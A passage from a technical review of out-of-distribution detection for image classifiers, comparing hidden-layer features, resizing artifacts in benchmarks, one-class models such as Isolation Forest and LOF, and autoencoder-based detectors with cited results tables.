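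DeepIF's mean AUROC was 0.714, clearly better than the Mahalanobis distance's 0.577, but it is still a weak detector. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed 80% of the unfamiliar lesions, while the Mahalanobis distance missed 93%. A network trained to output its own confidence along with the diagnosis had a lower mean AUROC, 0.678, but did better than DeepIF on four of the eight held-out classes. However, its mean accuracy on familiar lesions was 86.1%, against 90.3% for the ordinary classifier that DeepIF leaves unchanged. The paper doesn't report results for the simplest test, the maximum softmax probability, so its results don't show how much the forests improve on it.

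DeepIF was also tried on three earlier layers. The last convolutional layer gave the highest AUROC for seven of the eight held-out classes. Averaged over all eight, the AUROC was about 0.71 at the last layer and 0.58, 0.55 and 0.53 at the earlier ones, so the earliest was barely better than chance. The exception was melanocytic nevi (common moles), for which the earliest of the four layers reached 0.66 and the last 0.63. The paper doesn't specify whether the four layers are consecutive or spread over the network. If they are consecutive, all four are near the end of the 152-layer network, and the early layers were not tested.

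### New classes, noise and pacemakers

The two papers used different networks, one-class models and images, any of which could explain why they disagree. The images are the most likely cause. Early features, such as those for edges and textures, can help when the unfamiliar photographs come from another source, but they may help less with a held-out skin disease, which appears in the same kind of close-up as the known ones. One can test this by keeping the network and the scoring rule fixed and changing only the unfamiliar images.

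Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this with an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They computed an "energy" score at every layer by raising *e* to the power of each output, adding up the results and taking the negative logarithm of the sum. The best layers for detecting new object classes tended to be late ones. The first layers were also good candidates for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur or fog.

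The gain from using a hidden layer instead of the logits also depended on how the unfamiliar images differed from the familiar ones. For Gaussian noise, the AUROC was 0.997 at the best hidden layer and 0.844 at the logits. For fog, it was 0.967 and 0.713. The gain was much smaller for the object classes of CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was 0.882 and 0.864. The hidden-layer figures are upper limits, because Guglielmo and Masana used the unfamiliar images to pick the layer. They also reversed the score at layers where the unfamiliar images had lower energy than the familiar ones.

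A one-class model fitted to an early layer will probably reject some known objects in poor conditions, such as a truck in fog, even when the classifier would label them correctly.

Late layers are not always best for detecting something new in an image, however. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays of patients without medical devices, then showed it X-rays with pacemakers. They averaged each channel and computed the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network. The AUROC was 0.571 at the last hidden layer and 0.751 at the best earlier point. When they trained on men's X-rays and tested on women's, the figures were 0.556 and 0.722, and the best point was somewhat earlier in the network than for pacemakers. They also pasted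 gray squares or white rings into X-rays, and the two shapes were easiest to detect at different depths.

Training a classifier to detect fluid around the lungs gives its last layer little use for information about a pacemaker, because a pacemaker is a poor indicator of fluid. But the features that separate seven skin diseases may well help to recognize an eighth. This would explain why the last layer did well in the skin study and badly in the pacemaker study, although no experiment has compared the two cases directly. The scoring rule may matter as well. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, reports that methods based on the Mahalanobis distance tend to do well when the context of an image changes and poorly when its class changes.

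### Traces left by resizing

Some of the benchmark results for early layers may reflect how the images were resized rather than their content. When a program shrinks a photograph from 256 × 256 to 32 × 32 pixels, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones. A careful method blends the 64, but the crudest method, nearest-neighbor interpolation, copies one and drops the rest. This turns fine detail into jagged edges and false patterns, known as aliasing. A layer that responds to edges and textures can pick up these patterns whatever the photograph shows.

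Many experiments use small versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which made two sets from each collection, one by cutting out patches of 32 × 32 pixels and one by shrinking whole images. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found in *CSI* that the shrunken sets contain artificial noise. To show how much this noise helps a detector, they built one without a neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels and measures how far the total is from the average for the training images.

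With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.957 on the shrunken LSUN images and 0.905 on those from TinyImageNet. When Tack and colleagues made new sets from LSUN and ImageNet with a sound resizing method, the AUROCs fell to 0.441 and 0.528, close to chance. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) also describes unintended artifacts in the released sets. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) compares several ways of resizing LSUN and reports that existing detectors have unusually low miss rates with nearest-neighbor interpolation.

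Wang and colleagues reran Abdelzad and colleagues' detector on images they shrank with a more careful method, Lanczos interpolation. They used iSUN to choose which layer the detector reads. The table compares miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and no change to the SVM's input.

| Classifier and unfamiliar images | Softmax, Abdelzad | SVM, Abdelzad | Softmax, Wang | SVM, Wang |
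|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, TinyImageNet | 35.5% | 25.6% | 67.4% | 64.1% |
| VGG-16, LSUN | 27.4% | 8.8% | 69.3% | 62.4% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 28.4% | 8.5% | 21.8% | 23.5% |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 36.2% | 7.9% | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| ResNet, LSUN | 27.8% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 31.2% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 21.2% | 4.4% | 66.6% | 42.8% |

The VGG-16 rows are easier to compare, because the ResNets had 44 layers in one study and 34 in the other. With careful shrinking, the SVM's miss rate on LSUN rose from 9% to 62%, and softmax got much worse too. On SVHN, whose images are already 32 × 32 pixels, softmax did slightly better than before. This suggests that aliasing had made LSUN much easier to detect. But the SVM's miss rate also rose on SVHN, where resizing can't be the reason, so differences in training or in the chosen layer must account for some of the change. The SVM still beat softmax in five of the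 six comparisons, usually by far less than in the original paper.

The pixel-difference detector reached an AUROC of 0.859 on SVHN, presumably because images of house numbers are smoother than ordinary photographs. It scored only 0.521 on CIFAR-100, so CIFAR-100 is a better test of whether a detector recognizes new objects.

Careful resizing may not remove every trace of an image's origin. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) examined networks that identify which of several web collections a photograph comes from. Each image was shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels and enlarged again, and only the difference from the original was kept. One network identified the collection correctly for 84.2% of ordinary images and 88.5% of these difference images. The paper attributes the result to resizing. But the difference images also contain the original's fine detail, so some of the clues could have come from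 cameras or file compression.

### Reading several layers at once

A developer usually doesn't know whether the unfamiliar images will contain new objects, noise or traces of another camera. Several methods therefore read many layers and combine the results.

Wang and colleagues fitted a one-class SVM to each of many layers and used the highest outlier score. A high score at any one layer is enough to reject an image, which makes false alarms more likely. If ten layers each rejected 5% of familiar images independently, together they would reject 40%, so the developer has to set the threshold on the combined score. With the 34-layer ResNet, the combination missed 12.2% of SVHN, against 42.8% for the single layer in the table. On TinyImageNet it missed 36.9% instead of 46.2%, but on LSUN the miss rate rose from 31.2% to 37.4%. Wang and colleagues also retrained the classifier together with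 the SVMs, so the method no longer guarantees that the classifier's labels stay the same.

Adding up the layers' scores is another option, but some layers should count more than others, and the weights are usually fitted on unfamiliar images. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the best weights for detecting gray squares made white rings harder to detect. They proposed dividing the network into four parts, each with its own detector, and rejecting an image if any detector rejects it. On pacemakers and women's X-rays together, the average of the detection rate and the acceptance rate for familiar images was 71.4%, compared with 67.6% for an equally weighted sum. They describe the 71.4% as an upper bound because they tuned the four thresholds on those same tasks.

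P-values avoid the need for unfamiliar images. Here a p-value indicates how often familiar images produce a value as extreme as the new one, so it puts all layers on the same scale. Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, in *ATS*, use p-values to adjust the softmax, a method called adaptive temperature scaling. For each layer, they replace negative values with zero and average all the outputs into one number. They compare this number with those of the training images and double the smaller of the two tail shares. If only 2% of training images have a higher average, for example, the p-value is 0.04. The p-values are then combined into a "temperature":

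*T* = −2 Σ ln *p*(*l*)

where *p*(*l*) is the p-value of layer *l*. A p-value of 0.5 adds 1.4 to the temperature, and one of 0.04 adds 6.4. The method divides all logits by *T* before the softmax, so unusual activity in the hidden layers lowers the confidence. Take the earlier cat with logits of 4 and 1 and suppose the method reads 20 layers. If every p-value is 0.5, *T* is about 28 and the highest probability is 52.7%. If every p-value is 0.04, *T* is about 129 and the probability falls to 50.6%. Both are low, but only the ranking of images matters for rejection. The label stays the same, because dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

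For an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered the average miss rate of the softmax test from 78.5% to 31.2% over eight unfamiliar datasets. Using the temperature alone gave a miss rate of 40.5%, so the two sources of information complement each other. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the miss rate rose from 82.3% to 87.0%. On ImageNet, with a 50-layer ResNet, the average fell from 66.5% to 42.7%.

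Krumpl and colleagues also tested which layers contributed most. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, shallow layers were best for SVHN and iSUN, and deeper layers were best for patches cut from LSUN. This fits the resizing explanation, since the iSUN images were shrunk but the LSUN patches were only cropped. With ImageNet as the familiar data, deeper layers mattered more for every unfamiliar dataset except Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothes.

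One number per layer is a very coarse summary, and DROOD keeps more of the detail. Kibinda-Moukengue, Baussard and Beauseroy, in *DNN Layers Features Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published it in 2025. It processes an image in these steps:

1. Take the maximum of each channel, which shows where the image best matches the filter.
2. For each known class, calculate how extreme this maximum is compared with those of the training images in that class.
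3. Estimate how common such a value is in each class, and add up the logarithms of these estimates over all channels in the layer. The layer now has one number per class.
4. Treat these numbers as a point, and average its distances to the five nearest training images.
5. Turn the average into a p-value by finding the share of held-out familiar images that lie farther away.
6. Multiply the p-values of all layers, and reject the image if the product is below a threshold.

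The third and sixth steps treat channels and layers as independent, which they aren't, because each layer computes its output from the one before, so the product is not a true probability. It can still rank images, and a developer can set the threshold on held-out familiar data.

With a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, DROOD missed 1.1% of TinyImageNet and almost nothing from LSUN or SVHN. The CIFAR-100 result is more informative because those images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, so traces of shrinking can't explain it. DROOD missed 14.5% of them and reached an AUROC of 0.971, while the Mahalanobis distance missed 37.5%. With a DenseNet, another convolutional network, DROOD missed 25.6%. Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues used five neighbors because that gave the best results. If they judged this on the unfamiliar test images, the figures are somewhat optimistic.

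Guglielmo and Masana had less success with combining layers. They collected the energy scores of all layers into a vector and measured its distance to the vectors of the nearest training images. The average AUROC was 0.851 for unfamiliar datasets close to CIFAR-10 and 0.890 for distant ones, compared with 0.876 and 0.912 for the logits alone. Using the Mahalanobis distance on the same vectors raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.918 to 0.943 but lowered it for CIFAR-100 from 0.864 to 0.660. This may be partly because a single energy value per layer contains little information about which objects an image shows, whereas DROOD keeps a value for every class.

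### Vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. The tokens pass through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention module exchanges information between the tokens, and a small feedforward network then processes each token separately. A one-class model could read the output of a whole block or of one of the modules inside it.

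*Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) compared features from different layers and modules of pretrained vision transformers by training linear classifiers on them. When the new images differed strongly from the pretraining data, the deeper layers became less useful, and the best features came from inside the feedforward network. When the difference was small, the normalized output of the attention module was best. The usual choice, the output of a whole block, was not the best in either case. The experiments measured classification accuracy, so these features still need to be tested for rejecting unfamiliar images.

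Guglielmo and Masana tested rejection with a vision transformer, and the best layer again depended on the data. With ImageNet as the familiar data and similar images as the unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was 0.741 at the best hidden layer and 0.629 at the logits. With CIFAR-10, the logits did better, with an AUROC of 0.909 compared with 0.794 at the best hidden layer.

In a broader comparison, *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of pretrained networks with ImageNet as the familiar data. They included CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. In most of them, the final layer was the best single layer and early layers did poorly. But the test favored the final layer to some extent, because the confidence scores for earlier layers came from passing their features through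 the output stage trained for the final one. A one-class model fitted directly to the earlier features might get better results from them.

Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers, always including the final one, gave the largest gains. CLIP improved most, while transformers trained on labeled images hardly changed. Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose the layers without using any unfamiliar images. For every possible combination of layers, they average each familiar image's scores across those layers. They then keep the combination whose averages are most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of their histogram.

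For one version of CLIP, this lowered the average miss rate from 42.3% to 30.7%. But the criterion uses only familiar images, so an improvement isn't guaranteed for every kind of unfamiliar image. On close-ups of textures, the miss rate fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, but on scenes from the SUN collection it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

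## Which one-class model works best on the same features?

Researchers who fitted different one-class models to the same layer's features have mostly found that comparing a new image with its nearest training images works best. Isolation Forest takes little compute to fit but often performs worst. The differences in performance are usually small, though, and rescaling the features can change the ranking.

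In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Luan, Gu and colleagues (2021) compared Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor (LOF) for use in safety-critical autonomous systems. Their monitor uses one of the two models to score features from one or more hidden layers while the network runs. They favored LOF for the quality of its decisions and its speed on new inputs.

They judged the decisions by precision (the share of rejected inputs that really are unfamiliar), recall (the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor rejects), F1 (a combination of the two) and accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct). Unlike AUROC, all four depend on the rejection threshold, so a model that ranks inputs well can still score poorly if its threshold is badly chosen.

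### Four models on one network

Mahjabin (2026), in *Anomaly Detection with Pre-trained CNN Features*, compared four models by AUROC on the features of ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network. Three of them were Isolation Forest, LOF and the one-class SVM. The fourth, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the directions in which the familiar features vary most and treats a point as unusual if those directions describe it badly. Each test had four steps:

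1. Choose two classes, usually similar ones such as beavers and bears, and treat one as familiar and the other as unfamiliar.
2. Remove both from the dataset, and fine-tune a ResNet50 that was pretrained on ImageNet to classify the rest.
3. Run the familiar class's training images through the network, average each channel of the last convolutional layer, and fit the four models to the resulting 2,048 features.
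4. Score test images from both classes.

Mahjabin ran this test on 20 pairs of classes. The table shows the average AUROC for each dataset.

| Dataset | PCA | One-class SVM | LOF | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (4 pairs) | 0.911 | 0.914 | 0.941 | 0.874 |
| Fashion-MNIST (4 pairs) | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.836 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-100 (5 pairs) | 0.848 | 0.850 | 0.853 | 0.773 |
| TinyImageNet (7 pairs) | 0.955 | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.925 |

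LOF had the highest average on every dataset, and Isolation Forest had the lowest. LOF came first on 14 of the 20 pairs, and Isolation Forest on only one. Isolation Forest did especially badly when bears were the familiar class and bowls the unfamiliar one, with an AUROC of 0.715 compared with LOF's 0.933. The table gives little reason to prefer PCA or the one-class SVM to LOF, although the thesis describes those two as the most stable models. LOF's worst result on any pair (0.657) was slightly better than theirs.

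LOF's lead over PCA and the SVM is small, however. On MNIST, it comes almost entirely from one pair of digits, 2 and 3. On TinyImageNet, every AUROC is a multiple of 1/2,500, which is consistent with 50 test images per class. A difference of 0.01 on one pair is therefore equivalent to 25 of the 2,500 comparisons between a familiar and an unfamiliar image.

The features mattered much more than the model on the harder photographs. When Mahjabin fitted the same four models to the raw pixels of TinyImageNet, their average AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.55, hardly better than chance. The network's features may have done better partly because it was pretrained on ImageNet, where it had probably learned to recognize the classes that Mahjabin later removed.

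The experiment also differs from the usual task of rejecting images unfamiliar to a classifier, because its familiar data are a single class that the network was not fine-tuned to recognize. A real detector has to accept all the classes that the classifier knows, and the ranking may change when the familiar data form many clusters. *Evaluation of outlier detection estimators*, by Rajborirug and Amor, compares LOF with Isolation Forest on ordinary tabular data to show that different algorithms do well on different datasets. However, it includes the outliers in the training data, which a one-class model should not have to deal with.

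### Scaling and the number of features

Mahjabin standardized the features before fitting the models: she subtracted each feature's mean over the familiar training images and divided by its standard deviation. She also tried leaving the features as they were, and standardizing them and then dividing each image's feature vector by its length. On TinyImageNet, the average AUROCs were:

| Model | Standardized | Unscaled | Standardized, then length 1 |
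|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.937 |
| One-class SVM | 0.953 | 0.831 | 0.913 |
| LOF | 0.962 | 0.888 | 0.695 |

LOF falls from first place to last in the final column. Standardizing moves the mean of the familiar images to zero, so the length of a feature vector becomes the image's distance from that mean. Dividing by the length then removes this distance and keeps only the direction. PCA's results are the same with and without standardization, probably because the software standardizes the data anyway.

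Scaling a vector to length 1 is not always a mistake. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses cosine distance, which also ignores length, in its nearest-neighbor test. But cosine distance measures directions from zero activation rather than from the average familiar image, so the discarded length means something different. A result for "LOF" or "nearest neighbors" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers scaled the features.

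The number of features seems to affect Isolation Forest more than the other models. Mahjabin first ran the same CIFAR-100 pairs with a small convolutional network that outputs 128 features, and Isolation Forest scored 0.878 to LOF's 0.898. With ResNet50's 2,048 features, LOF's score fell by 0.04 and Isolation Forest's by 0.10. This fits the earlier calculation that a path of a few cuts is likely to miss the unusual features when there are many others. But the two networks differ in much more than their number of features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

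In Mahjabin's tests of three ResNet50 depths, LOF had the highest average at every depth on all four datasets, but its lead over the forest changed in mixed ways at earlier layers. Between the last layer and an earlier one with 512 features, the lead shrank from 0.080 to 0.034 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.067 to 0.028 on MNIST, stayed at 0.037 on TinyImageNet, and grew slightly on Fashion-MNIST. When Mahjabin combined the last layer's features with those of earlier layers, the one-class SVM overtook LOF on CIFAR-100, but LOF stayed first on the other three datasets.

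### An Isolation Forest on softmax probabilities

The softmax probabilities are a much smaller set of features, with one number per class. The simplest test for unfamiliar images uses only the highest probability, but the others may also be informative. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, therefore fitted an Isolation Forest to all the probabilities, using a held-out set of familiar images. They trained classifiers on five datasets and tested each on six collections of unfamiliar images.

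They also tried a supervised alternative, gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. They trained it to distinguish the softmax outputs for familiar images from those for Food101, a collection of food photographs that they left out of the tests. Each cell in the table gives the average AUROC, followed by the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

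| Familiar images | Highest probability | Isolation Forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (2 classes) | 0.98, 2% | 0.98, 3% | 0.98, 7% |
| Cassava leaves (5) | 0.85, 69% | 0.86, 77% | 0.88, 40% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 0.89, 37% | 0.92, 30% | 0.91, 29% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 0.86, 50% | 0.71, 94% | 0.87, 43% |
| Car models (196) | 0.66, 96% | 0.78, 75% | 0.99, 4% |
| Average | 0.85, 51% | 0.85, 56% | 0.92, 25% |

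On average, the forest ranks images no better than the highest probability alone, and it misses slightly more unfamiliar images at the same false-alarm rate. Diers and Pigorsch argue that the forest should work because familiar outputs form tight clusters, one per class, while unfamiliar outputs are spread out between them and should be easier to isolate. This may hold for ten classes, but the forest fails on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. With that many clusters, outputs that fall between them can be as hard to isolate as familiar ones.

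A classifier might give an unfamiliar image a probability of 1% for each of the 100 classes. Diers and Pigorsch used label smoothing, which trained their classifiers to aim for about 80% on the correct class and 0.2% on each of the others. On any one feature, about 99 in 100 familiar images therefore have a value near 0.2%, and the rest are near 80%. A random cut between these values puts the unfamiliar image on the majority's side about 99% of the time. Repeated cuts leave it there, even though no familiar image has such a flat set of probabilities. This is the ghost-cluster problem in 100 dimensions. The highest probability is enough to show that the image is unusual, because it is 1% instead of about 80%.

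With two classes, an unfamiliar image of the same kind has a probability of 50% for each class, while familiar images have probabilities near 10% or 90%. The first cut puts it with one of these two groups of familiar images. It lies outside that group's range, so further cuts tend to isolate it quickly.

The forest beat the highest probability on the 196 car models, so a large number of classes is not always a disadvantage for it. The car classifier mislabeled 34% of the familiar cars, and one car in twenty got a highest probability below 8%, so the highest probability was a poor guide to what was unfamiliar. Gradient boosting's AUROC of 0.99 shows that the other probabilities contained useful information, but the forest used only part of it.

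The forest's advantage on CIFAR-10 comes partly from two of the six "unfamiliar" collections, which contain cars, cats and dogs. These are all CIFAR-10 classes, so the classifier could have labeled many of the images correctly. On the cars, the forest reached an AUROC of 0.942, while the highest probability reached only 0.699. Without these two collections, the forest's average AUROC is 0.963 and the highest probability's is 0.952, but the forest's miss rate is slightly higher, at 14% instead of 12%.

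### A misleading error rate

Diers and Pigorsch emphasize another measure, "OOD error", on which the forest appears to do better than the highest probability, with 26% against 30%. They define it as the number of misclassified unfamiliar images, but their detailed results fit the error rate over all images, familiar and unfamiliar. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the highest-probability test rejected 5% of the familiar images and missed 30.96% of the unfamiliar ones. The two sets are equally large, so the error over all the images is (5% + 30.96%)/2, or 17.98%, which is the OOD error they report.

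The forest uses a different threshold. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its error always equals the share of unfamiliar images in the test, which is 50% when both sets have 10,000 images and 15.86% when the unfamiliar set has 1,885 images of cassava leaves. A detector that accepts every image would have the same error. The likely cause is scikit-learn's default threshold, a score of 0.5, which apparently no image exceeded.

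The opposite happened on cassava leaves, where the forest's OOD error was only 22%, compared with 57% for the highest probability, but the forest missed more unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Most of the unfamiliar collections are several times larger than the cassava test set, so a strict threshold can produce a low overall error even if it rejects many leaves. The OOD errors therefore depend on the methods' thresholds as well as on how well they separate the images.

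### Training on food photographs

Gradient boosting has the best averages in the comparison, but most of its advantage comes from the car and cassava classifiers. On cats and dogs it missed more unfamiliar images than the highest probability did, and on CIFAR-100 its AUROC was only 0.01 higher.

Its success also depends on how closely the softmax outputs of the unfamiliar images resemble those of food photographs. When the CIFAR-100 classifier received close-ups of textures, boosting reached an AUROC of 0.955. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, it reached only 0.696, well below the 0.839 from using the highest probability as the score. The CIFAR-10 result shows that examples of one kind of unfamiliar image don't always generalize to others, particularly when the others look much like the familiar images. Diers and Pigorsch argue that such examples often do generalize. A developer who wants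 to train a detector on familiar images alone can't use boosting.

### One cloud or one per class

Neither the thesis nor Diers and Pigorsch tested the Mahalanobis distance or plain nearest-neighbor distance, two common choices for a classifier's features. *COMBOOD* (2026) compared them on the last hidden layer and found that nearest neighbors were faster and more accurate, whether the unfamiliar images were similar to the familiar ones or very different. It also tried the Mahalanobis distance on a simpler summary, the extreme values of the features. This version was fast and worked well on many very different images, but was far from satisfactory on similar ones.

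The shape of the familiar data is one possible reason. Suppose a single feature separates cats from dogs, with cats around −10 and dogs around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an airplane lands at 0. If the developer pools all the training images, their mean is 0, so the airplane's Mahalanobis distance is 0 and it counts as the most ordinary image possible. The distance is 10 if the developer uses either class's own mean and standard deviation instead. The nearest-neighbor distance is also large, and the developer can compute it without knowing which images are cats.

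In *Comparative Analysis of OOD Detection Methods Using Deep Learning on Benchmark Datasets*, nearest neighbors and a kernel density estimate, which adds up a point's similarities to the training data, both beat the Mahalanobis distance on features of MNIST digits. The paper suggests that the Mahalanobis distance did worse because the experiment pooled all ten digits into one Gaussian cloud. LOF also did worse than nearest neighbors, although it doesn't assume a single cloud. LOF did well in the ResNet50 thesis, but the thesis didn't test the simpler nearest-neighbor rule, so it doesn't show that LOF is better.

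Researchers usually avoid this mistake by using one mean per class and, as *ReMaD* (2026) explains, a single covariance matrix for all classes. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for each class from 2,048 features. A shared matrix can use all 50,000 images, but it requires the features of each class to be spread in a similar way.

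That assumption can also fail, because trucks photographed from the front and from the side may form two clusters with their mean in the empty region between them. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) splits each class into clusters and draws a box around each one. Boxes aligned with the feature axes ignore correlations between features, as Isolation Forest cuts do, but several small boxes avoid enclosing the space between distant clusters.

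An Isolation Forest can also benefit from being fitted separately to each class. DeepIF, which uses one forest for each diagnosis, did better than the Mahalanobis distance on skin lesions. This result is consistent with the ResNet50 thesis, which compared the forest with other models. Separate forests have a drawback when there are many classes. If a detector keeps the lowest of 100 outlier scores, a low score from any one forest can make an unfamiliar image look ordinary, so the developer must set the threshold on the lowest score and not separately for each forest.

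Some evidence also favors the Mahalanobis distance. *Don't Collapse Your Features* recommends a "multi-scale" version of it over the other detectors tested, including nearest neighbors. However, the paper tested nearest neighbors only on the last hidden layer, so the two detectors may not have used the same features.

Errors in the training data can also affect the choice of model. According to scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, the one-class SVM is sensitive to outliers among its training examples. If it is fitted to a large, carelessly labeled class, its boundary may enclose some of the mislabeled images.

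### Memory and speed

Isolation Forest needs the least storage. For 50,000 training images with 2,048 features each, at four bytes per number, LOF and nearest neighbors store about 410 megabytes. For the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, they store about 10 gigabytes, unless the developer keeps only a sample. The Mahalanobis distance needs about 17 megabytes for its covariance matrix, plus a little for the class means. A forest of 100 trees has at most 51,100 branching points and endpoints, which fit in one or two megabytes regardless of the number of training images.

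The forest is also easier to refit, which is why *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2025) chose Isolation Forest for its deep features. It reports that computation grows in proportion to *n* log *n* for the forest, *n*² for LOF and *n*³ for the one-class SVM, where *n* is the number of training images. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 images would then multiply the work by about 12 for the forest, 100 for LOF and 1,000 for the SVM. If the forest uses a fixed-size subsample, the work of building the trees doesn't grow with *n*.

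Speed on new images is less predictable. LOF can need far more operations per image than an Isolation Forest, yet Luan and colleagues favored it partly for its efficiency at this stage. Running time also depends on how many operations can run at once. Processors can do many multiplications in parallel, but each step down a tree has to wait for the result of the previous one. LOF also needs much less computation when the training set is small. The classifier often runs on a graphics processor while standard versions of both detectors run on the main processor, so even a simple detector can take a noticeable share of the total time. A developer with a strict time limit should therefore measure both models on the hardware that will run them.

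## What does an autoencoder add?

Unlike a classifier, an autoencoder learns features without labels, by compressing each image and then rebuilding it. An unusual compressed version or a poor copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Each sign catches some images that the other misses, so combining them usually helps. On photographs, however, an autoencoder that works on pixels is a weak detector. One that rebuilds a classifier's features has done much better, though only in fairly easy tests.

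### Copying an image through a bottleneck

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder *g* turns an image *x* into a short list of numbers, the latent code *g*(*x*). The decoder *f* turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to make the copies as close as possible to the originals:

loss = (1/*N*) Σ ‖*xᵢ* − *f*(*g*(*xᵢ*))‖²

Here *N* is the number of training images, and ‖…‖² is the sum of squared differences over all pixels. If the code were as long as the image, the networks could pass every pixel through unchanged and learn nothing useful. Developers therefore usually make the code much shorter, so the encoder has to keep what most helps rebuild the training images.

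*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) shows how the size of the code affects copies of MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels. With a code of 16 numbers, most copies were easy to read. With 8 numbers, a 4 came back as a 9 and a 2 came back looking like a 3. A code of 64 numbers gave much better copies.

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between a new image and the autoencoder's copy of it. The usual test rejects an image when this error is high, because an autoencoder trained only on familiar images should copy other images badly.

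Suppose the training images have just two pixels, which are always equally bright. An autoencoder with a one-number code can store the average brightness and write it into both pixels. It reproduces (0.3, 0.3) exactly, but it turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the test detects the mismatch between the two pixels.

### Why unfamiliar images can have good copies

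The same autoencoder also copies (100, 100) perfectly, even if no training image was brighter than 0.4. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that every linear autoencoder has this weakness. It learns a flat surface through the training data, such as the line of equal brightness, and rebuilds any point on that surface without error, however far the point is from the training data. ReLU autoencoders can do the same, because outside the range of the training data they often behave linearly, as ReLU classifiers do.

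Pixels have a limited range, so Bouman and Heskes also looked for failures on images. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7, chose a code away from those of the training images, and decoded it. The resulting image resembled no digit in particular, but the autoencoder reconstructed it with an error of only 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for its training images.

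The autoencoder can't have caused these failures by copying every pixel, because its two-number code is far too short. However, the decoder itself had generated both images, which made them easy for it to reproduce. The effect also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and it sometimes appeared or disappeared from one round of training to the next. The experiment proves that such failures exist, but it doesn't measure how often real images cause them.

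Autoencoders can also fail on photographs for a more ordinary reason. To copy varied images, they must learn to represent edges, textures and patches of color in many arrangements, and unfamiliar photographs are made of the same parts. So an autoencoder that can rebuild cats, trucks and ships can probably rebuild a chair. In *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates*, Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) warn that a plain autoencoder easily turns into a general image compressor, whose error no longer rises on new kinds of images. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) gives the same warning.

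*A Joint Representation Learning and Feature Modeling Approach for One-class Recognition* (Perera and Patel, 2021) lists results that fit this explanation. In each test, one class is familiar and the others are unfamiliar. Reconstruction error reached an average AUROC of 0.897 on MNIST digits but only 0.594 on CIFAR-10 photographs. With birds as the familiar class, the AUROC was 0.489, slightly worse than chance.

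The error also depends on how simple an image is. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) gives the extreme case of an all-black image. If the layers only compute weighted sums of their inputs, without adding constants, the output is also black and the error is zero, whatever the training images looked like.

### Isolation Forests and neighbors on latent codes

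A developer can also ignore the copies and fit a one-class model to the latent codes of the training images, as with a classifier's features. *Investigating the Potential of Latent Space for the Classification of Paint Defects* proposes running an Isolation Forest on latent codes to flag possible new kinds of defects for review.

Ascarate and colleagues compared this design with reconstruction error on two image collections without class labels. The Mars collection has 9,124 typical training images from a rover's camera, and its unfamiliar images show unusual terrain. The galaxy collection has 59,730 training images, and its unfamiliar images are 924 galaxies that at least 90% of volunteers called odd. Each cell gives the AUROC for Mars, then for galaxies.

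| Outlier score | Raw pixels | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.541, 0.661 | 0.591, 0.712 | 0.530, 0.700 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.669, 0.740 | 0.681, 0.754 | 0.664, 0.741 |
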